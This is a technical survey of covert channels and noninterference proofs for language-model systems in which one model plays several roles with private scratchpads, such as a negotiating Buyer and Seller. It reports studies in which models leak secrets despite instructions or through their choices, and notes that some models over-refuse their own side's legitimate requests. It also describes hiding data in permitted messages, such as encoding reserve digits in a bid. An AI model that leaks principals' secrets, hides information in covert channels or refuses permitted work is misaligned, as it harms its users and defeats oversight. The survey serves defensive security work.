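# Covert Channel Analysis for Language Model Systems with Several Roles and Private Scratchpads

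## Roles, private scratchpads and covert channels

Covert channel analysis is the search for ways one part of a computer system can pass information to another part that the system's security policy forbids from receiving it. Engineers developed it from the 1970s on for operating systems shared by people with different security clearances. The same problem now occurs in systems built around a large language model, because a developer can have one model play several roles in one conversation. Each role has its own instructions and its own limits on which text it may read. A role can also have a private scratchpad, which is text it writes for itself and the other roles may not read.

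In a marketplace that negotiates sales for its customers, a single model might play Buyer, Seller and Mediator. Buyer's scratchpad holds a reserve price, the most that Buyer's user will pay, as a four-digit number such as 7350. To someone with no other information, all 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999 are equally likely, so learning the full number gives log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Learning only whether it is 5000 or more gives one bit, which can be enough to change the outcome of the negotiation.

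| Part | What it holds or does | Who reads or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Public transcript | Offers and messages so far | All roles and their users |
| Buyer's scratchpad | The reserve price, Buyer's plans | Buyer |
| Seller's scratchpad | The lowest price Seller may take, Seller's plans | Seller |
| Mediator's scratchpad | Notes towards a settlement | Mediator |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Every role computes with the same copy; nothing changes them during a negotiation |
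| Orchestrator | An ordinary program that assembles each role's prompt, calls the model and passes messages on | Handles the text of every role |
| Server | The machine that runs the model | Other customers run their requests on it too |

Researchers already build systems much like this. In the bargaining experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer has a private value and a seller has a private cost, each drawn at random between 20 and 100. Every reply has a message field, which the other side sees in full, and a separate field for private reasoning.

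### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector) that it revises in each layer. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. Position i computes a query qᵢ, each position j up to i supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and position i receives a weighted sum of the values, with weights proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the key vectors. At the last position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. Later tokens need the earlier keys and values, so the server stores them in a key-value cache.

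A model cannot keep a secret in its cache. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the weights and the preceding tokens completely determine the cache's contents, since chance enters only through the token that the program draws. If a model "thinks of" a number and never writes it down as tokens, the choice leaves no trace in the hardware.

### Why a role needs somewhere to write

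So Buyer must have its reserve price written down somewhere. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that the public transcript cannot be the only place. Let H be the public history so far and x the latest input. A public-only agent draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x), which depends only on H and x. The task supplies a set of possible secrets and a rule that gives the one correct reply for each combination of secret, history and input. No public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. Hidden-state consistency requires all the agent's replies to be the correct ones for one fixed secret. Public underdetermination requires the history to stay compatible with at least two secrets until the rules of the game themselves determine the secret.

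The proof carries over to the marketplace. Suppose Buyer's rule is to accept any price at or below its reserve, and that after some rounds reserves of 4200 and 6100 are both consistent with everything Buyer has said. Seller then offers 5000. Buyer must refuse if its reserve is 4200 and accept if it is 6100. But a public-only Buyer has the same distribution over replies in both cases, because the history and the offer are the same. That distribution can't assign probability 1 to both refusing and accepting, so Buyer fails for at least one of the two reserves, even if it randomizes its replies.

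The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It requires an input that separates the two candidates, which the proof takes for granted and Kocakir and Ugurdag state as a condition. It also does not show that a public-only agent must contradict itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host for a guessing game with five-digit numbers who, at every turn, randomly picks a number that still fits the history and answers as if it had been the secret all along. This host never contradicts itself, but it has no secret until its last answers leave only one possible number. In 300 simulated games, its opponents needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. This approach could work for a game host, but not for Buyer, because its user fixed the limit beforehand and a plausible limit invented along the way would be wrong.

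Real assistants do worse than this ideal host. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In every game it said it had picked a number, but between the fourth and seventh turns its answers became contradictory, so that no number could fit them all.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested how a private memory affects the problem. They let a game run for four turns and then copied the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked a yes-or-no question about one of five candidates that fitted the play so far. The agent passed if it confirmed the secret it had named and rejected the rest. On Hangman, four open-weight models with only the transcript passed in 2 to 12% of runs, and commercial-style memory systems that look up earlier conversation did about as badly (0 to 14%). Agents that kept all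 their hidden reasoning passed in 82 to 98%. Most agents with a much smaller private note passed in 76 to 100% when a fixed program had the model rewrite the note at every turn. These agents usually needed under 100 tokens of memory, about a tenth of what the full reasoning takes up. Agents did less well when the model decided when to update the note, with one model passing in only 12% of runs.

A private place is necessary but not enough. In a second game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models, Qwen3-32B, reached only 18% with the rewritten note. That model strongly tended to name the illness in public.

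Baldelli and colleagues assumed in their Hangman work that chat services discard a model's hidden reasoning after every turn, but this assumption is now outdated. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning by default, according to the company's documentation page *Context windows*. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes encrypted reasoning items that the calling program sends back with the next request, and Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. An orchestrator can therefore carry a scratchpad from turn to turn without being able to read it.

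### Three ways to keep a scratchpad private

The visibility mask is the rule that determines which parts of the text each role may read. A developer can enforce it in different places.

The easiest method is to leave the secret in the prompt, where the model can read it, and add an instruction not to reveal it. This relies entirely on the model's behavior, and models have a poor record. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as representatives of someone with private facts, such as a car seller who would take $12,000 but says not to tell. Nine of the models chose sensibly what to refuse, but still leaked in 12% of runs on the main set of tasks and 18% on a fresh set. Three others leaked in only 3% and 1% of runs on the same two sets, because they refused nearly everything, including most of what their own side legitimately asked for. These averages mix prompts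 with and without extra rules about loyalty, so they are not the best results a careful prompt can achieve.

Agents can also reveal a secret through their actions without stating it. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) told web-browsing agents not to disclose personal details to any site, let them read a private fact on one page, and then sent them to another page with a choice of options. In 61.1% of sessions, the agent picked the option that matched the secret, even though a neutral option that completed the task just as well was always available. This figure shouldn't be generalized to other settings, because the test pages had a labelled option for every possible secret and most ordinary pages don't.

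A second method takes the decision away from the model. The orchestrator builds a separate prompt for each role and leaves out whatever that role may not read. Seller's prompt contains the public transcript and Seller's own scratchpad, but not 7350. This works because, according to OpenAI's documentation, each request to the model is independent and stateless, so the model receives only what the program sends or tells the service to fetch from a stored conversation. Privacy then depends on the program, which must correctly split every reply into public and private parts and keep private text out of shared logs, summaries and error messages.

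Negotiation benchmarks mostly use separate prompts to keep each role's private text from the other. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the buyer's reply includes its estimate of the seller's limit, and the program withholds that block from the seller. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), each agent writes a private "mental model" of its opponent before every public message, and the program then drops it from the dialogue history. This scratchpad lasts only one turn, so it isn't memory in the sense of the Hangman experiments. Separate prompts don't prevent a role from leaking its own secret, though. The buyer's prompt has to contain 7350, and its bid depends on that number. That is presumably why *TERMS-Bench* also uses the older method of telling its agents not to reveal private information in their messages.

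The third method keeps all text in one context and blocks forbidden reads in the model's attention. The program adds minus infinity to the attention score between a Seller token and a token in Buyer's scratchpad. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the scratchpad token gets no weight. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies this kind of mask in every layer so that the questions in one request, and the answer options under each question, cannot affect one another.

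A mask hides a passage only if it covers every route information can take. Russinovich (2026) explains in *What the Model Cannot See* that attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in a pure transformer, so blocking it in all layers and heads is enough to shut a passage off from the rest of the text. Some newer models also have recurrent layers, which pass a running state along the whole text, and an attention mask doesn't block that state. Even a perfect mask leaves the length of the hidden passage visible, because the passage shifts the positions of the text after it.

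It also matters when a mask takes effect. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes masks that start partway through a text. Whatever the model computed from the hidden passage before that point stays in the cache. This is the normal case for Buyer, which has to read its scratchpad to write a bid. The hidden states at the bid's tokens therefore depend on the scratchpad, and if Seller attends to those stored states, it receives more than the printed words. Separate prompts avoid this problem because the model computes the bid's states afresh from the words alone.

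Serving software is also a practical obstacle. *MEMENTO* (April 2026) reported that its developers knew of no production serving framework with built-in support for masks that differ by request and change as the text grows, so they had to patch one.

### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the underlying difficulty. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls keep the service away from everything except its input, but it must read that input, and its owner must get a copy of the bill. A dishonest service can encode the customer's data in the amount billed. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, which would still be enough to reveal Buyer's reserve price.

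Lampson sorted such paths into three kinds. *Storage* is anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read. For example, whether a file is open or closed works as a shared yes-or-no variable, and two programs can use three files to send each other a stream of bits. *Legitimate channels* are the ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are those not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the system. The service computes heavily or lightly, and another program observes the effect on its own speed. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) treats the bill as a covert channel, but Lampson classed it as a legitimate one.

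To prevent leaks through the bill, Lampson proposed letting the customer work it out and the service accept or reject it, as with a purchase order. It's hard to see how this would apply to Buyer, which would have nothing left to negotiate if somebody else chose every bid. Lampson also allowed an easier option, which is to accept some leakage and limit how much a channel can carry.

Another of the note's conditions seems to conflict with the Hangman theorem. Lampson held that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next, but Buyer needs a memory to do its job. The orchestrator, a trusted program, meets both requirements by storing the scratchpad and passing it to the model only on Buyer's turn, while the model itself keeps nothing between calls. If the orchestrator makes a mistake in doing this, neither requirement is met.

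The meaning of "covert channel" has shifted since. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, notes that people now count storage and timing channels as covert, and use "information hiding" for cases where two parties who are allowed to communicate hide information in permitted messages. Under the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, a channel is covert if a process can use it to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, whatever the channel was intended for. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), with Virgil Gligor as its main author, quotes that definition but prefers a narrower one, under which a channel between two parties is covert only if the policy forbids them to communicate at all. Buyer is allowed to talk to Seller, so the narrower definition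 would exclude a bid of 5073 whose last two digits stand for the first two digits of the reserve. The broader definition is therefore more useful for roles that have to communicate.

The marketplace's policy determines whether the path from Buyer's scratchpad to Mediator is a leak. The path is a permitted flow if the policy lets Mediator read both scratchpads, and a leak otherwise.

In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value, directly or indirectly, and the other reads it. In a timing channel, one party varies its use of some resource, and the other notices the change in its own response times. Gligor adds that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between the two. Millen first encountered the problem with a disk quota. A program with secret data used up the quota, and a program without clearance could detect this. A marketplace where all three roles share one token allowance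 would create much the same channel if Seller's prompt shows how many tokens are left.

### Who is watching

What leaks depends on who is observing. Another role, such as Seller, receives only tokens, but these already reveal a good deal. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists what a passive observer can learn from a negotiation: the size, speed and trajectory of concessions, the number of rounds, and the response times. Seller can get all of these from the transcript except response times, which are also available if the orchestrator timestamps messages.

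Seller's user sees the same transcript and can also time the replies. A long pause before Buyer refuses may mean that the offer was close to the limit. The user may also learn the length of hidden text. Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output and reports the token count with each response, so a marketplace that passed these figures on to both sides would leak information to Seller's user much as Lampson's bill does.

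The third observer is another customer of the same server, who takes no part in the negotiation and cannot read it. This customer can observe only how Buyer's requests affect shared hardware, such as when busy processors slow a reply. Servers also keep prefix caches, which store key-value entries for reuse when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. If customers share a cache, an unusually quick reply can mean that somebody recently sent the same opening text. Instructions, separate prompts and attention masks do not change what this observer can see. Gligor's guide makes the general point that channels of this kind appear whenever parties share hardware such as processors, memory and buses, regardless of policy.

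## What it means for one role not to affect another

To prove that an observer learns nothing from Buyer's scratchpad, we first need an exact definition of "learns nothing". Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition in 1982 and called the property noninterference. They modeled a computer as a machine that accepts inputs from several users. Each input can change the machine's internal state and produces an output that only the user who entered the input receives.

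### Deleting one side's inputs

Let X and Y be two users, and let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Y(w) is the output Y receives for that last input if the machine started in its initial state. w/X is the sequence that remains after deleting, or "purging", all of X's inputs from w. In the notation of the National Computer Security Center's guide, X is noninterfering with Y if

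Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every possible w that ends with an input from Y. Y then sees exactly what it would have seen if X had never used the machine.

In the marketplace, let X be Buyer's side and Y Seller's side. Suppose for now that the model always picks its most probable token, so that the same inputs always give the same output. Here is a short negotiation in which Buyer only writes private notes:

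| Turn | Input | Seller's output, full history | Seller's output, Buyer's inputs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer saves its reserve, 7350 | | (deleted) |
| 2 | Seller asks for the latest bid | "No bid yet" | "No bid yet" |
| 3 | Buyer saves a note, "open at 6000" | | (deleted) |
| 4 | Seller asks again | "No bid yet" | "No bid yet" |

The two columns agree, so this history gives no evidence of interference. If Buyer instead bids 6000 publicly on turn 3, Seller's output on turn 4 is "6000" with the full history and "No bid yet" after the purge. That single history is enough to show that Buyer interferes with Seller, but proving that Buyer doesn't interfere would take an argument about all histories.

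The definition covers whole histories because a leak may not appear until a later turn. Suppose the orchestrator adds a summary of all notes, including private ones, to the public transcript after turn 3. The leak affects Seller's output on turn 4 but not on turn 2, so a check of only the output right after each Buyer input could miss it.

Purging also hides more than Buyer needs to hide. Everyone in the marketplace knows that Buyer has a reserve, and only the number is secret. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, distinguish definitions that protect the occurrence of secret events from definitions that protect secret data. The second kind is common in research on programming languages. The substitution test checks whether data is protected by comparing a run in which the reserve is 7350 with a run in which it is 4200 and everything else is the same. A system that satisfies the purge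 definition always passes this test, because removing Buyer's inputs makes the two histories identical, so Seller's output must be the same in both.

However, noninterference has a gap that matters for scratchpads. It protects only what users put in, not secrets the system produces itself, as McLean pointed out in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990). His example is a machine that turns public seeds into secret cryptographic keys. Even if the machine also output every key publicly, it would satisfy the definition, because there would be no secret input to delete. Buyer's plans are similar. The reserve comes from Buyer's user, but the model writes the plans and may base them entirely on the public transcript. McLean's remedy is to also count the program that produces a secret as a secret input. In the marketplace, that means treating Buyer's instructions and every call that runs Buyer's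 turn as inputs from Buyer's side, so that the purge removes the plans as well.

### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can try every history, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, replaces histories with single steps. Two states of the machine are Y-equivalent if they give Y the same output for the same input, and if any further input takes them to states that are also Y-equivalent. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes every state to a state Y-equivalent to the original.

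Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the version that people can use in a proof. The prover first chooses, for each user u, which states "look the same" to u, and then has to establish three conditions:

- Output consistency: if two states look the same to the user who acts, the action produces the same output in both.
- Step consistency: if two states look the same to u, they still look the same to u after the same action in both.
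- Local respect: if the policy forbids a user to affect u, that user's actions leave the state looking the same to u.

Comparing two copies of the machine shows why these conditions are enough. Both copies start in the same state, but one runs the full history and the other runs the purged history. When an action survives the purge, both copies perform it, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to u. When the purge deletes an action, only the first copy performs it, and local respect means that u can't see the difference. The copies still look the same to u at the end, so output consistency gives u the same output from both. Rushby also proves a converse, which is that every secure system has some definition of "looks the same" that meets all three conditions, but the prover still has to find it.

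For the marketplace, take the state to be the public transcript, Buyer's scratchpad and Seller's scratchpad. Two states look the same to Seller if they agree on the transcript and Seller's scratchpad. Output consistency holds if the orchestrator builds Seller's prompt only from those two parts. Local respect holds for a private note because saving it changes only Buyer's scratchpad. If Seller's prompt also shows the remaining shared token allowance, examining the single step of writing the note is enough to show that local respect fails, because that step reduces the allowance.

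According to the National Computer Security Center's guide, the method works on formal specifications and possibly on source code. Doing it by hand may be impractical for a large system, and in 1993 there were no automated tools for systems of significant size. The guide recommends it more for showing that trusted processes are isolated from one another than for analyzing operating system kernels, where many operations share variables. An orchestrator that keeps prompts apart therefore looks like a good candidate. The proof doesn't have to cover the weights, as long as the model's output depends only on its prompt.

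### When the model samples

The program usually draws tokens at random, so the same history can produce different outputs and Y(w) is no longer a single value. An early extension of noninterference to such systems compared which outputs are possible. This definition, called Generalized Noninterference, requires that anything the public side could observe remains possible when secret inputs are inserted or deleted. McLean showed how weak this is with a system that prints, at random, either the secret or a random string of characters. Any printed string could have been the random one, so the system satisfies the definition even though it regularly prints the secret.

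A less obvious leak is possible through frequencies alone. Suppose Buyer starts every message with "Hi" or "Hello", with these probabilities:

| Reserve | "Hi" | "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5000 | 90% | 10% |
| 5000 or more | 10% | 90% |

Buyer can use either greeting whatever the reserve, so a test that checks only which outputs are possible won't detect a problem. But if Seller initially considers the two ranges equally likely, a single "Hello" raises the probability of the upper range from 50% to 90%. If Buyer picks each greeting independently, Seller can guess the range from the more common greeting in five messages and be right 99.1% of the time.

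Comparing which outputs are possible under each secret is close to useless for language models. The model's final softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every text is possible for every secret unless the program excludes unlikely tokens.

The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Write h for everything Seller has observed so far, v for what it observes next, and r and r′ for any two reserves. The requirement is

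P(v | h, r) = P(v | h, r′).

McLean's Flow Model is a condition of this kind. If the earlier public values are known, also knowing the earlier secret values must not change the probability of what the public side holds at a given moment. Gray (1992) worked out the probability theory for a general class of systems and gave two definitions, one derived from Goguen and Meseguer's and one from the Flow Model. He proved that the second is strictly stronger.

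Noninterference in this form doesn't prevent lucky guesses. Seller might write "7350" in a message without any information about the reserve. The definition allows this if Seller is no more likely to write "7350" when the reserve is 7350 than when it is 4200.

Once probabilities are involved, a correlation between secret and public data doesn't show that one affects the other. McLean describes a system that copies every public message into a secret audit file before publishing it. The file predicts the next public message perfectly, but no information flows from the file to the public, since both have the same public source. McLean thought that taking the whole public history into account might deal with such cases, but left open whether it always does. An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing the audit file directly. If the public message stays the same, the file isn't the cause.

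The other complication is that the party holding the secret may react to what it sees. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) shows this with an encryption box. The sender enters a bit, the box combines it with a random bit k by exclusive or (⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1), and the public sees the result. Because k is random, the public output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the sender enters. If the box shows k to the sender one step in advance, the output is still perfectly random for any list of inputs fixed beforehand. But a sender who wants to transmit bit b can now enter k ⊕ b, and the box then publishes k ⊕ b ⊕ k = b, so the sender can transmit any message without error.

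Gray and Syverson therefore require the probabilities to match for every strategy, where a strategy chooses each input based on what has happened so far. Buyer follows such a strategy because it reads the transcript before every bid. Replaying a fixed list of Buyer messages and checking what reaches Seller could miss a leak that a live Buyer would produce.

They are just as strict about what counts as an observation. They divide time into ticks of the best clock that both sides can share, and treat the absence of a new message at a tick as an event. Anyone writing a proof about Buyer also has to decide what counts as an observation. If v contains only the words that Seller receives, the result doesn't cover response times.

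### Letting information through by one route

Buyer can't do its job if it satisfies any of these definitions. If it were noninterfering with Seller, it would be the public-only agent of the Hangman theorem, which can't keep to a limit its user has set.

So the policy must let Buyer's scratchpad affect Seller through Buyer's public messages while forbidding every other route. Rushby explains why ordinary noninterference cannot express this, using the example of a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive in plain text on a "red" side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, their headers go through a bypass because network switches have to read them, and both leave on a "black" side. Forbidding red to affect black would stop the intended traffic, but allowing it would also permit a direct wire from red to black.

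Rushby, following Haigh and Young, solves this by deleting fewer actions. A policy lists which parties may directly affect which others. The new purge keeps an action if a chain of later actions could have carried its effect to the observer along permitted links, and deletes it otherwise. Such a policy is called intransitive because it can let A affect B and B affect C without letting A affect C directly.

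To apply this to the marketplace, split Buyer into Notes, which writes to the scratchpad, and Release, which reads the scratchpad and posts a bid. Notes may affect Release, and Release may affect Seller, but Notes may not affect Seller directly. Consider this history:

| Turn | Action | Ordinary purge | Path-restricted purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes saves the reserve, 7350 | Deletes | Keeps |
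| 2 | Release posts a bid, 6000 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | Notes saves "next bid 6800" | Deletes | Deletes |
| 4 | Seller reads the latest bid | | |

Under the ordinary purge, Release computes a bid from an empty scratchpad, so Seller will probably read something other than 6000 and the system will fail. The path-restricted purge keeps turn 1, because Release acted after it, and removes only the note on turn 3. Seller reads 6000 with or without that note. If Seller's screen also showed the number of notes in Buyer's scratchpad, the count would be two with the full history and one after the purge, and the system would rightly fail.

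Of the three unwinding conditions, only step consistency has to change. It now compares two states only if they look the same both to u and to the party that acts. This allows the new bid to depend on the scratchpad, which Release may read. Rushby also derives a simple check for systems with proper access controls. If one party can change a storage location and another can read it, the policy must allow the first to affect the second directly. A log file that Notes can write and Seller can read would fail this check.

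These definitions are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at such policies was incorrect. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also incorrect, which is partly why he had a computer check the proof of his own theorem. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) examines a range of meanings for policies like this one, so anyone claiming a proof should say which meaning it uses.

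A larger limitation is that the policy restricts only the route that information takes. Rushby treats the required behavior of the encryption unit and the bypass as a separate problem. The marketplace would still satisfy the path-restricted policy if Release posted the entire scratchpad as its bid.

### Limiting what the released text reveals

Restricting the content requires stating what Seller may learn. Declassification is the deliberate, permitted release of information derived from private data, and many ordinary programs need it. For instance, even when a password checker rejects a guess, the guesser learns that the password is something else.

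*A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, proposes a definition for such programs. The programmer marks the expressions whose values the program may reveal, called escape hatches. A program meets the definition if any two initial memories that agree on all public data and on the value of every marked expression lead to the same public results, provided the program finishes in both cases. The observer may therefore learn the values of the marked expressions, but nothing else about the secrets.

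One of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples is a program that publishes the average of some secret salaries. With two employees, salaries of 2 and 3 have the same average as salaries of 3 and 2, so an observer must not be able to tell these cases apart. A program that only computes and publishes the average meets this requirement. A program that first overwrites the second salary with the first does not, because it publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other, even though the line that publishes the result is the same in both programs. To rule out such programs automatically, Sabelfeld and Myers give typing rules that forbid a program to change a variable before using it in a marked expression, and they prove that every program that follows the rules is secure.

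Another of their examples closely resembles Buyer. An electronic wallet holds a secret amount, and a shop may learn whether it is at least the price of an item. The attack repeats the question with different prices to extract the amount bit by bit. In the marketplace, Seller could halve the remaining range with each question, for example by asking whether Buyer would pay 5000, then 7500, then 6250. Fourteen truthful answers determine any four-digit reserve, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384 exceeds 10,000.

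Delimited release rejects the wallet attack because it fixes the marked comparison at its value in the initial memory. It permits the answer for one price, and the later answers reveal more than that. But a policy that allowed a truthful answer for every price Seller might name would permit the release of the whole reserve, so the policy has to limit the number of questions as well as their form.

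Making every question a binding offer prevents the halving search, because Buyer's first yes ends in a sale. But Seller can still start at 9900 and lower the price by 100 at a time. If Buyer accepts the first price within its limit, it pays 7300, just 50 less than its maximum.

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what information a system releases, who controls the release, and where and when it happens. Delimited release mainly covers the "what", but they give an example of why the "who" matters too. A shop may log up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase, but if an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the full number. They also show that marking a reversibly scrambled secret for release is the same as marking the secret. For example, a policy that let Buyer publish 9999 minus its reserve would also let it publish the reserve.

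Sabelfeld and Sands describe the general idea with groups of secrets. The analyst assumes that the observer already knows whatever the policy permits, and shows that it learns nothing more. If Seller may learn only whether the reserve is at least 5000, the reserves fall into two groups, and all reserves within a group must look the same to Seller. This policy would be too strict for Buyer, which should refuse an offer of 7000 if its reserve is 6100 but accept it if its reserve is 7350. Both reserves are in the same group, so the policy would require the same response. A workable policy has to permit Seller to learn at least what the agreed bargaining rule reveals.

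### Three grades of guarantee

These definitions give three levels of guarantee for Buyer and Seller. Let m be the text that Buyer releases on a turn, and let o be everything else Seller's side can observe on that turn, such as the arrival time or a token count. As before, h is what Seller's side has observed so far, and r and r′ are two possible reserves.

The strictest grade is no effect at all:

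P(m, o | h, r) = P(m, o | h, r′) for all r and r′.

Buyer's bids can't meet this requirement, but other parts of the system can. For example, Seller's opening price should not depend on Buyer's reserve if Buyer hasn't spoken yet. A proof would have to show that every operation satisfies the three unwinding conditions, using probabilities where the model samples. If all roles share one context, the proof would also have to show that the attention mask prevents the hidden passage from contributing to what the model computes for Seller.

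The middle grade is no effect except through released text:

P(o | h, m, r) = P(o | h, m, r′) for all r and r′.

Once Seller has the text, nothing else it observes may depend on the reserve. This is a path-restricted policy, and the proof has to show that the release step is the only way information can leave the scratchpad. Most of the proof concerns the orchestrator, and a theorem about agent programs can supply part of it. The proof can treat the model as a black box that turns a prompt into probabilities. Response times are harder to handle, because Buyer may write a longer private plan when an offer is close to its limit. Either the orchestrator would have to send replies on a fixed schedule, or the policy would have to permit the delay explicitly.

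The third grade adds that the released text reveals only what is permitted. Let g(r) be the information about the reserve that Seller may learn. Besides the condition on o, the system must satisfy

P(m | h, r) = P(m | h, r′) whenever g(r) = g(r′).

Together, the two conditions cover everything Seller's side observes, because P(m, o | h, r) = P(m | h, r) · P(o | h, m, r) and neither factor changes between reserves with the same g.

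This proof has to establish a property of the model's choice of words for every possible history. Proving the exact form looks hopeless if Buyer's prompt contains 7350, because replacing it with 7351 changes the numbers the model computes, and there is no reason to expect the probabilities of all possible messages to stay exactly the same.

The orchestrator can avoid the problem by withholding the exact reserve from Buyer. Suppose the policy lets Seller learn the reserve rounded down to a multiple of 500. The orchestrator then tells Buyer that its limit is 7000, and every reserve from 7000 to 7499 produces the same prompt and therefore the same probabilities. Seller can learn no more than the rounded figure, however many questions it asks. That figure is one of 20 values, or about 4.3 bits. However, Buyer will refuse an offer of 7200 that its user would have accepted.

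If Buyer does need the exact number, we can require only that the probabilities be nearly equal. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines noninterference for language model agents with a tolerance ε. For a chosen type of bad output, such as a reply containing a secret marker, an attacker's text may change the probability of that output by at most ε, compared with harmless text for which the permitted information is the same. The paper considers an agent that reads hostile documents, but we can compare two reserves in the same way.

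Their tests search replies for the exact marker. A match proves a leak, but they acknowledge that the tests can miss leaks because the model can paraphrase. A test that searched Buyer's messages for "7350" would miss "a little over seventy-three hundred". A small ε can also add up over a long negotiation. If each of Buyer's messages has a 1% chance of revealing its reserve, the chance that at least one of 50 messages does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

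## Proofs about attention masks

A proof needs no tolerance ε if the software completely cuts the connection between two pieces of text. An attention mask can do this inside the model, and the proof requires no knowledge of what the model has learned.

In October 2026, Russinovich proved a noninterference result for a marked passage, or span. The barrier adds one condition to the attention mask in every layer and every attention head: a token outside the span may not attend to a token inside it. Tokens inside the span can still attend to one another and to earlier text. The result depends on three conditions:

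- The span keeps the same position and the same length in tokens.
- The software blocks every path from the span to positions outside it, in every layer.
- The software is deterministic and batch-invariant, so a request always produces exactly the same bits, whatever other requests the server computes alongside it.

Under these conditions, replacing the span's content with anything else of the same length does not change any number the model computes outside the span.

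The proof compares, layer by layer, a run in which the span contains 7350 with one in which it contains 4200, assuming both numbers take up the same number of tokens. Before the first layer, each hidden state depends only on its own token and position, so all states outside the span match. Now suppose they match after some layer. In the next layer, a token outside the span combines its own state with the states it attends to. The states outside the span match by assumption, and the mask gives those inside zero weight. The states inside don't affect the other weights either, because a blocked score adds nothing to the sum that normalizes them. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so the outside states match again. The same argument applies to every layer up to the last, so the probabilities of the next token match too.

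In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related theorem and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. If no attention links lead from a passage to a later token, either directly or through intermediate tokens, the derivative of that token's hidden state with respect to the passage is zero.

They also show why a very small attention weight can't replace a mask. In one of their constructions, an attention head gives a passage a weight of only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, but a different passage in the same place gets a weight close to 1 and reverses the output. This can happen because a passage's content determines its keys, which affect how much attention it receives. If Seller hardly attends to a scratchpad containing 7350, that doesn't prove it would ignore one containing 4200.

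### Checking the software

The condition about exact bits is there because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2048. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 gives 2050. A server may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests to process. The barrier would still work mathematically, but a tester who compared two runs would see small differences and couldn't easily tell them from a leak.

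Russinovich therefore tests each model on the software that actually serves it. There are four self-tests:

- Replace the span's content with other content of the same length, and check that every number outside the span is identical to the last bit.
- Check that the total attention weight from outside the span to tokens inside it is exactly zero.
- Run documents with no marked passage, and check that the barrier changes nothing.
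- Put facts only inside the span and ask about them. The ordinary model answered eight out of eight such questions, and the model with the barrier answered none.

Ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters passed all four tests, including models with recurrent layers and mixture-of-experts models, both of which need extra work. The attention weight into the span also stayed exactly zero when one model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

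The bit-for-bit comparison is much more informative than looking for the secret in the model's answers, which might wrongly suggest that the barrier leaked. With the barrier on, about 5% of the five-word sequences in the hidden passages still appeared in Gemma-3-4B's output, because the visible text contained the same phrases. The model also answered yes to 35% of questions about whether a document mentioned something from the hidden passage, but it did so about equally often for documents without marked passages, which shows a tendency to agree.

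Noninterference doesn't rule out correct guesses. Russinovich asked Qwen3-Coder-80B to review 18 files, each with a block of vulnerable code hidden from the model. It flagged a vulnerability in 44% of the files, compared with 17% when the same files contained harmless code and nothing was hidden. The model was shown a function with a missing body, and it either reported the gap or guessed the problem from the function's visible first line.

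The mask also has to cover the right tokens. Buyer writes its own scratchpad, so it could accidentally write the marker that ends the private passage, which would make everything after the marker visible. Russinovich recommends escaping such markers or making them random, so that text inside a passage can't end it early.

### Buyer has to read its own scratchpad

This barrier is too strong for Buyer, whose public tokens have to attend to its scratchpad. When they do, information from the scratchpad can reach Seller through the hidden states of the bid, which is the indirect path mentioned earlier.

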